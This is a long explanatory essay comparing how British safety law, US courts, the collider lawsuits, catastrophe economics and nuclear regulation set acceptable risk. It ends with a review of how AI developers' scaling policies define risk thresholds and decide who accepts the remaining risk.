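HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. A £60,000 safety system that eliminated it would be compulsory at a factor of 10 but not at a factor of 2, and the company would have to justify using the smaller factor. With the 2008 value for each death and the other figures unchanged, the benefit rises only to about £10,850.

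The probability matters far more, because HSE says that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance of this explosion were 1 in 10,000 a year, the company might have to spend about £930,000. A disproportion factor of 10 would therefore only offset an ordinary error in the probability. HSE expects companies to check whether varying their assumptions changes the answer. If a key input could be wrong by a factor of three, a precaution that costs only twice the permitted maximum is not clearly unreasonable.

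HSE restricts what companies can include in the calculation. They can count the cost of installing and running a safety measure, including permanently lost production, but must subtract any savings it brings. They cannot count costs that fall on other people, whereas a court deciding a negligence claim may consider what the public would lose if a company took a precaution. A cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, or excuse a company from following good practice unless the company's alternative is unequivocally at least as effective.

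HSE's guidance lets companies discount future costs at 3.5% a year and future safety benefits at 1.5%, because people value safety more as they grow richer. A £1,000 safety benefit 25 years from now therefore counts as about £690 today, while a £1,000 cost at the same date counts as about £420. Like the disproportion factor, the lower rate for benefits favours spending on safety.

### What HSE does when it cannot estimate the risk

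These calculations need a probability and a list of possible harms, and for new technologies either may be missing. HSE distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. Under uncertainty, analysts know what could affect the outcome but cannot say precisely how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. The data may be sparse, their model may be wrong, or the outcome may depend on small differences in the starting conditions. Ignorance means they have not thought of something that matters, so the hazard is missing from their list and more calculation does not help. HSE's remedy is to consult people from many disciplines and publish its thinking early, so that outsiders can point out what it has missed.

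When facts are missing, HSE makes cautious assumptions. If nobody can say how likely an event is, analysts may assume that it will happen and concentrate on the consequences. If they do not know the consequences, they assign assumed ones. HSE calls the results credible scenarios. These range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on how uncertain the analysts are. If a chemical might cause cancer, for example, HSE may assume that it does and require very strict controls. HSE does not treat an absence of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, although it gives that absence some weight if people have looked thoroughly for a long time.

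The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventive action. HSE invokes it when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and the uncertainty is too great to evaluate the possible outcomes with confidence. Good reason can come from the activity's similarity to something known to be dangerous, or from a sound theoretical explanation of how harm might come about, peer reviewed if necessary, even if nobody has been hurt. Requiring good reason keeps pure speculation from triggering precaution, but a danger that nobody can yet explain may not qualify.

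When HSE invokes the precautionary principle, it usually lets the activity continue but asks for stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, especially where the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. It considers a ban if the benefits cannot justify the risk. Its guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations also applies precaution to individual safety measures. If the science is too uncertain to rule out a measure on grounds of cost, the company should expect to have to adopt it.

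HSE still expects some extreme possibilities to be left aside. In 1992 its inspectors required new nuclear plants to withstand any earthquake with a yearly chance of at least 1 in 10,000. HSE asked for margins of strength because it thought it unreasonable to demand proof that a plant could cope with every imaginable natural disaster. Those disasters would include the impact of a large meteorite, which would cause widespread destruction whether or not it hit a reactor.

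In 2001 HSE said that society regards some consequences as "too extreme" to accept the hazard, however unlikely they are. Neither FN line can represent that view. Both fall towards zero as the number of deaths rises but never reach it, so they allow an accident of any size if it is rare enough. To treat some outcomes as unacceptable at any probability, HSE would have had to end the lines at a maximum number of deaths, and it did not give one.

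Its examples don't supply a precedent either. The substances it describes as banned include 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very difficult to contain, and pottery glazes that had poisoned many workers with lead. These were banned because the harm was too likely, not because it was too extreme. HSE also said that it would never license a reactor of the type that exploded at Chernobyl, but it was objecting to a design in which losing cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction. Britain kept running reactors of other designs. Their worst accidents would also be terrible, but HSE considered such accidents far less likely.

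### Mistakes in applying the limits

Companies that run hazardous sites set their own risk targets, and many borrow HSE's figures without understanding them, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018). The criticism is based on safety consultants' experience, not a systematic survey, but HSE also found in 2009 that companies generally justified such targets poorly. A target that is too loose leaves a plant without enough protection, while one that is too strict may lead a company to buy an expensive safety system it does not need.

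An individual risk limit applies separately to each person, however many people are at risk, but companies commonly make the error of dividing it by the number of people. If the limit is a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 for one person, it is still 1 in 100,000 for each of ten people, not 1 in a million. A company worried that one accident could kill all ten needs a societal limit. Many companies also use a grid that sets a maximum frequency for each level of severity. Stanley and colleagues point out that nobody can derive such a grid from individual limits, which cover only one level of severity, the death of the person concerned.

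Another error is to apply a limit for total risk to each accident separately. Suppose twenty different accidents at a plant could each kill the same worker, and the engineers allow each one a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. Every accident appears to meet HSE's limit, but the worker's total risk is about 1 in 50 a year. The engineers should have divided the limit among the accidents.

Specialists disagree about which hazards to count in individual risk. Stanley and colleagues define it as the total risk from every hazard a person meets, at work and at home, whereas HSE's 1992 limit for the public covered the risk from any single large plant. They also describe societal risk as one figure, the number of possible deaths multiplied by the yearly frequency. That figure is easy to compare with a target, but unlike an FN curve, it does not distinguish small accidents from disasters.

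## Catastrophic and unknown risks strain both tests, 1980 to 2010

Negligence and ALARP both compare the cost of a precaution with an estimate of the risk. In 1980 the US Supreme Court had to decide what a regulator may do when it has very little evidence for such an estimate. The case concerned benzene, a component of petrol that causes leukaemia at high concentrations. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, but its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet.

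In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five of the nine justices struck down the new limit but disagreed on the reasons. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, the largest group on the winning side, held that a safe workplace need not be free of risk. OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

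These illustrations differ by a factor of a million, and most real disputes fall between them. They also use different units. The water figure is for a single drink, so someone who drank three glasses a day for 70 years would run a total risk of about 1 in 13,000. Stevens did not want a rigid numerical test, and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions, "risking error on the side of overprotection". Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

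Later events support Marshall. OSHA reissued the same limit in 1987 with a full risk assessment, which estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers. That is almost a hundred times the risk in Stevens's petrol example. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court had decided that once OSHA shows a significant risk from a toxic substance, it must reduce the risk as far as feasible without weighing costs against benefits. American workplace law therefore places a heavier initial burden on the regulator than section 40 of the British Act does, but may then require more of the employer.

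### The suits against the collider

OSHA could study people who had breathed benzene, but the alleged danger from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) had no victims to study. The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons at very high energies. Before it started up in 2008, a few critics feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Most physicists who had considered the question ruled this out.

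In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They alleged that it might turn the Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter, or start a runaway reaction by creating magnetic monopoles. They sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's governing council.

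The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010). According to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the judges found that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and that the US government did not control the collider. A Swiss court had already dismissed another suit because a treaty gave CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request to halt the LHC and gave no reasons in its brief e-mail.

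In BVerfG (2010), a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to make Germany use its CERN membership to limit the energy of the collisions. The court held her complaint inadmissible but explained when the state must protect people from a theoretical danger. The greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Current science and technology must "practically exclude" harm on an apocalyptic scale. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible way such harm could happen, or at least cannot completely rule one out, a state that takes part in the activity must stop taking part.

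On its own this would be a very strict rule, but the court also set requirements for anyone who warns of a harm. They must explain coherently how the harm could come about, address the counterarguments and not contradict the accepted background knowledge of the field. They cannot just demand that the government refute them, because then anyone could stop a research project by inventing a danger specific to it. These requirements are no looser when the alleged harm is larger. Possible harms that fall outside reasonable scientific doubt are residual risks that all citizens have to bear.

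The court contrasted the collider with nuclear power, where everyone agreed that reactors contained lethal radioactivity and argued only about whether engineers could control it. It also left the scientific assessment to the government, since judges cannot settle a controversy in physics.

The ruling largely replaces assessing how probable a catastrophe is with assessing how good the argument is that it could happen. It therefore does not cover a real danger that nobody can yet explain, and neither does HSE's requirement of "good reason" for precaution. It also assumes that the experts whose background knowledge sets the standard are reasonably impartial.

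### How a judge could assess the experts

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, considered how an American judge might decide the collider dispute if a suit got past jurisdiction. Courts rarely forbid conduct for negligence alone when nobody has been hurt yet, but Johnson found cases in which they did. In *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), a railway sued to stop a mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused, thinking a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed, declaring that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

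Taken literally, that principle would have required closing the railway too, since trains also kill people. The danger was also much less remote than the collider's. Even the trial judge thought the mountainside would probably slip, and doubted only whether a slip would damage the railway. The case is good authority for stopping negligence before anyone is hurt, but it gives only weak support for acting on a one-in-a-billion chance.

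Johnson thought the usual test for a temporary injunction would not help much either. One version asks whether the claim raises "serious questions" and whether an injunction would prevent much more hardship than it would cause. The loss of the Earth always outweighs the considerable hardship of idling thousands of scientists. The ruling then depends on whether the physics raises serious questions, which a judge cannot determine by checking the equations.

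The Hand formula has a similar problem. If the loss (L) is infinite, the expected loss P × L is infinite for any probability above zero, even one in a trillion. If P is exactly zero, Johnson takes the expected loss to be zero. CERN's main safety paper found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes, which could mean that the probability is zero or that it is tiny. A judge using the formula would have to allow the experiment on the first reading and ban it on the second.

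He suggested that judges examine how the scientists had reached their conclusion. Judges could ask whether the underlying theory was new or changing quickly, whether the work might contain ordinary mistakes, whether group loyalty had discouraged doubt, and whether the assessors had something to gain. These questions were relevant to the collider. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might if space had extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, but a leading expert questioned that theory the next year. CERN's 2008 review added evidence from the survival of certain dense stars. All five members of the group that wrote it worked in CERN's theory division.

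Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, added that a safety assessment may depend on knowledge that the experiment is supposed to produce. For example, nobody had observed a black hole evaporating, and the LHC was one of the few places where somebody might.

Judges have long experience of assessing witnesses' motives, so these questions suit them much better than particle physics does. The answers help a judge decide how far to trust a reassurance, but they don't show how likely the disaster is. Scientists with an interest in a conclusion can still be right, and a field that keeps revising its arguments may be improving them. Johnson thought the odds of disaster were very slim and would not say whether a court should have stopped the collider. A judge would need to use both his questions, to test the people offering reassurance, and the German court's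 rules, to test the person raising the alarm.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Johnson took part of his argument about mistakes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose a report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability also has to include the possibility that it isn't:

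P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report calculated. The correction is tiny in absolute terms, so it hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it may turn a calculated 10% into 10.001%.

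A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. The rate would be between 1 and 10 per 1,000 under one statistical model if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physical scientists may make fewer mistakes, but they still make them. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, American designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

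Ord and colleagues then calculated how strong the LHC's safety case would have to be. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

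This last probability is the weakest part of the analysis, because a bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger. In one of their own examples, an earlier American collider ran for five years before physicists noticed a gap in the argument for its safety, which used the survival of planets and stars as evidence. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it looks. But correcting the argument reduced the upper limit on the risk from two in a billion a year to less than one in a trillion.

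Under the formula, independent arguments can together still establish that a risk is small. If two such arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the original example, that brings the overall risk back down to about two in a billion. Truly independent arguments are hard to get, because specialists who share a theory may share its mistakes. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real.

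### Pricing the end of the world

Richard Posner, who had made the Hand formula famous, applied cost-benefit analysis to extinction in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He valued the human race at $600 trillion. This came from $50,000 a life for six billion people, doubled to allow for future generations. For the earlier American collider, he assumed a one-in-10-million chance of disaster in each of ten years. Once he had discounted future costs and benefits, the result was

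$2.1 billion in benefits − $1.7 billion in costs − (1 in a million × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

On these figures the experiment was not worth running, but Posner admitted that he had chosen the value of the research arbitrarily. Johnson raised that value from $250 million to $350 million a year and lowered the value of a life to $35,000, which turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. At the more usual $5 million a life, the expected loss would be about $30 billion before discounting. American common law gives no damages for death itself, so a court that valued lives as the common law does would put the loss from a painless extinction at zero.

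Posner's other method avoids having to estimate the probability. If society spends C each year to prevent a loss of L, the spending breaks even when it reduces the yearly probability of that loss by

P = C / L

At the time, NASA was spending about $4 million a year on finding large asteroids. If extinction is counted as a $600 trillion loss, that spending is worthwhile when it reduces the yearly chance of extinction by at least 1 in 150 million. If astronomers think a search could reduce the risk by more than that, the budget is probably too small. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the total risk of a large impact is about one in a billion a year. By that estimate, $4 million would be too much unless the search also protects people from smaller, more common asteroids.

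The method helps expose inconsistency, since it shows what officials would have to believe for their budgets to make sense. But it does not show that they have good reasons for those beliefs. For example, a government that has never thought about a danger spends nothing on it, and so behaves as if its probability were zero.

### Expected losses that never stop growing

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the expected loss can be infinite even when every possible loss is finite. His argument starts from the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. When consumption falls to a fraction c of its present level, an extra dollar is worth 1/c^η times as much as it is today. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost nine-tenths of its consumption.

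It then matters how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall relatively slowly. The figures below are invented.

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

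Each further row adds 1, so the total grows without limit, and so does the amount people should give up now to have a little more in those disasters. In Hand's terms, B is always smaller than PL, and every precaution that helps is required. Weitzman argued that ignorance produces fat tails. When people have few observations, they cannot be sure how widely outcomes vary, so they cannot give extreme outcomes the very low probabilities that would keep the total finite. He called the result a dismal theorem.

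HSE's gentler line for large accidents, which has a slope of −1, has a similar property. Each tenfold increase in the death toll adds the same number of expected deaths, so the total would grow without limit if the population did. With a slope of −2, each increase adds fewer expected deaths than the last, and the total converges.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the infinite result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought the second condition implausible, because it implies that society would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of total ruin. People accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits. Governments can also learn as the climate changes and adjust their policies,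 which should make the worst outcomes less likely.

Nordhaus was right that the infinity depends on the assumptions. If the value of an extra dollar in the table were capped at 10,000, the total would be about 2. But someone has to choose the cap, and if the tail is fat enough, that choice can determine the answer. Weitzman had conceded this. He wanted economists to admit how much their results depended on their assumptions about the worst cases, and did not want society to spend everything on climate change. A court applying the Hand formula would face the same choice, and it would have no precedent for valuing a civilisation.

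Another objection to any test that gives great weight to remote catastrophes is that it would prohibit almost everything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this as "Pascal's mugging", in which someone can stop any activity by alleging a large enough disaster. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses cancel. This answer works only when nobody has a reason to think one choice is more dangerous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the objection has little bearing on AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

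### Damage that the defendant cannot pay for

Even if a court values a catastrophe correctly, victims can collect only what the defendant owns. Steven Shavell, an economist of law at Harvard, modelled how this limit affects spending on care in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company chooses how much to spend on care, x, which reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). The best choice for society minimises x + p(x) × h, where h is the harm. Under strict liability, a company with assets y smaller than h instead minimises x + p(x) × y, so it spends too little on care.

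Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage and its probability is 1% divided by the number of millions of dollars spent on care. The best amount to spend is $10 million, which leaves a 0.1% chance of an accident. A company with assets of $400 million does best for itself by spending $2 million, which leaves a 0.5% chance.

Negligence can do better because a company that takes the required care is not liable. In Ramakrishnan's example of an AI developer, if a court requires $10 million of care, any company with more than $2.5 billion will comply, even though $2.5 billion would cover only a quarter of the damage. A company with less will find it cheaper to run the risk. Shavell pointed out that companies with too few assets to cover the damage also have less reason to buy liability insurance and more reason to take up dangerous activities. Some scholars would narrow the gap for AI by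 awarding punitive damages in smaller cases.

Congress had faced this problem with nuclear power. In 1957 a government study estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies were unwilling to build without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of that year required operators to buy the available insurance, added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at the combined $560 million. After the worst accident in the study, victims could have recovered at most 8% of the property damage.

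Congress later replaced most of the government's share with an industry pool. If damage exceeds one operator's insurance, every reactor operator must contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. Together with the $500 million of insurance for each site, the pool can now pay about $16 billion. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims need not prove negligence. The Supreme Court upheld the cap on liability in 1978, partly because Congress had promised to take whatever action was necessary if damage exceeded it.

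By Shavell's reasoning, a cap weakens the incentive to take care, because a rich operator behaves as if it had only the capped amount to lose. The pool partly compensates by giving each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. But the sums are still small for a catastrophe. In 2016 the Japanese government put compensation for the Fukushima accident at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. Price-Anderson solved the investors' problem and gave victims a surer source of payment, but it left preventing severe accidents mainly to the safety regulator.

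### The nuclear regulator's safety goals

In a 1986 policy statement on safety goals, that regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explained how much risk it was willing to accept. The NRC said that nuclear power should not add significantly to the risks people already face, and that its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways to generate electricity. It turned the first goal into two numerical targets. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

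The average American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal allowed about 5 in 10 million from reactor accidents. The yearly chance of dying of cancer was about 2 in 1,000, so the second allowed about 2 in a million. The NRC also proposed that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. A hundred reactors that just met this guideline would have one such release every 10,000 years on average.

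These goals guide the regulator, but individual plants do not have to prove they meet them. The binding standard is "adequate protection" of the public. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may when considering improvements beyond that level. HSE similarly combines a ceiling on risk with a duty to make worthwhile improvements, but American law never defined its ceiling as a number.

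The goals for deaths, like other limits on individual risk, are the same for a reactor in a desert and one beside a city. They also leave out contaminated land and the cost of moving people away, which can be very large even in an accident that kills few people. The guideline on large releases covers some of this, but the reliability of a one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on the calculation behind it.

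Nuclear engineers have a partial answer to that problem. Their models also predict failures of pumps, valves and backup generators, which happen often enough for inspectors to compare the predictions with experience. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check for any estimate of a rare disaster. The check can reveal a bad model long before a catastrophe does, but only if the catastrophe would begin with the same kinds of failure.

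## AI developers and researchers write their own thresholds, 2023 to 2026

When AI developers began to set limits for their own models, they had no record of failures like the nuclear industry's, and no regulator had told them how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the company's original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the first version also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

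### What counted as acceptable

The promise resembles HSE's ceiling on risk, but Anthropic never expressed its ceiling as a number. It listed capability thresholds and paired each with safeguards intended to reduce the risk to acceptable levels. A model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic then had to make the model hard to misuse, even for people who kept trying, and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by anyone other than a state. A higher threshold concerned help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic expected this threshold to require stronger safeguards but had not yet specified them.

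In practice, the acceptable risk was therefore whatever remained once the listed safeguards were in place. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had adopted the safeguards but not whether they were sufficient. Anthropic said it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development in choosing them, and thought they were achievable with enough investment and planning. This approach is closer to reasonable practicability than to a limit that applies regardless of cost.

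If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the policy required it to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. Section 40 of the British Act similarly puts the burden of proof on the party with the evidence, but a court decides whether the proof is good enough, whereas Anthropic judged its own. After the first year, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which can make a model look less capable than it is. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that that ability was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

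### Thresholds for risk and for capability

In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues gave the first full account of the alternative, a threshold for the risk itself. An example would be a rule that a model must not raise the chance of criminals doing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds and with compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure and to forecast before training, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

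They saw several advantages in stating the risk directly. A company that has fixed its limit in advance finds it harder to decide, once a model is ready, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. The company can spend its safety budget more consistently across different dangers, and it can replace a safeguard with a better one, because the limit does not specify how to meet it. The main disadvantage is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. A model also has many harmful and beneficial uses, and whoever sets the limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these.

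Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 50 people with basic training try each year to make a biological weapon that could kill thousands, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding without AI. A company decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such an attack. That allows an extra two in a million for each of the 50 people, so the model crosses the capability threshold if it raises each person's chance above three in a million.

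Now suppose the model would raise it to ten in a million. That adds about 1 in 2,200 to the yearly chance of an attack, which is over the limit. Safeguards that stopped nine in ten of these people from getting the model's help would reduce the added chance to about 1 in 22,000, and the company could release the model. But if 500 people tried instead of 50, the added chance would return to about 1 in 2,200. No test of the model would reveal this, because such tests don't measure how many people would attempt an attack. The calculation is still useful, since it shows which assumptions the capability threshold depends on.

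Koessler and colleagues thought that companies and regulators should not treat risk thresholds as strict rules until risk estimates improve, and that regulators were the most legitimate people to set them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". The wording let them define these thresholds by capability, and the leading developers mostly did.

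### From acceptable risk to justified risk

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise about acceptable levels of risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the old policy committed the company to limit the risk from its own models whatever other developers did, whereas society should care about "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

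The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that developers of dangerous models make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but says it "cannot commit to following" its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It plans to keep its existing safeguards against weapons misuse, or better ones, and to publish goals for improvement that are "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether and why the company believes the risks of its models "are justified by corresponding benefits". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still requires this explanation.

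Comparing all the benefits with all the risks is a less demanding test than negligence law. Suppose a release would bring the world $100 billion of benefits and $10 billion of expected harm, and a $1 billion safeguard would remove $9 billion of that harm. Releasing the model without the safeguard easily passes the benefit test but is negligent under the Hand formula. HSE would go further and reject some risks whatever the benefits. The new test is also looser than the one Google set in 2018, when it said it would go ahead with risky applications only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues called this a very vague risk threshold, but the word "substantially" gave safety some extra weight, as gross disproportion does in Britain.

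Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, most of which depend on its competitors. These promises cover "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument, it must match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay if necessary.

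These clauses do not require a delay when a competitor is close behind and careless, although total risk may then be at its highest and Anthropic rewrote the policy to deal with that case. Since April 2026 the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too, and Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" doing so, but a court could enforce little on the basis of that wording.

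### A capability that proved hard to measure

The threshold for automating AI research matters more than the others because it determines when the promises to delay apply. It has also been difficult to define. Under the February 2026 definition, a model would meet the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. If a measure of scale normally grows by a factor of 9 in a year, it would grow by a factor of 81 at the doubled rate.

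The July version compares the rate of progress with both the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while other obstacles halved it, the overall rate would stay the same and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, reasoning that progress would probably continue steadily instead of speeding up. This is a defensible definition of runaway progress, but it could leave the threshold uncrossed at a company whose research already depends heavily on AI.

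On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is a forecast. But outsiders cannot check the forecast because some of the data behind it is confidential. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July.

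Koessler and colleagues preferred capability thresholds because developers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. That is true of a test in which a model answers questions about laboratory work, but much less true of this threshold, which requires Anthropic to predict future progress and judge how much of it AI caused. These are the same kinds of judgement that make risk estimates unreliable.

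Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop work. Its policy calls for measures such as keeping detailed records of its AI development, using AI to search them for signs of trouble, and testing its models more systematically for dangerous tendencies. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

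### Who accepts the remaining risk

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also leave the decision to insiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate decides, with advice from an internal safety group. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a corporate governance body decides. It reviews a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

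| | Test | Who decides | How competitors affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Benefits justify the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Most promises to delay depend on what competitors can do or how careful they are |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Chief executive or delegate | OpenAI may relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without one, subject to conditions |
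| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The safety case is adequate | Corporate governance body | Google DeepMind's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's framework comes closest to stating a risk threshold, because it defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But it does not state how unlikely such harm must be. The terms "adequate" and "justified" specify neither severity nor likelihood. An employer accused under the 1974 Act also first judges for itself what is reasonable, but a court can later reject that judgement. None of these frameworks gives an outsider that power. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's external review of some Risk Reports, in which reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

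In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on risk or said what capability would make it pause development.

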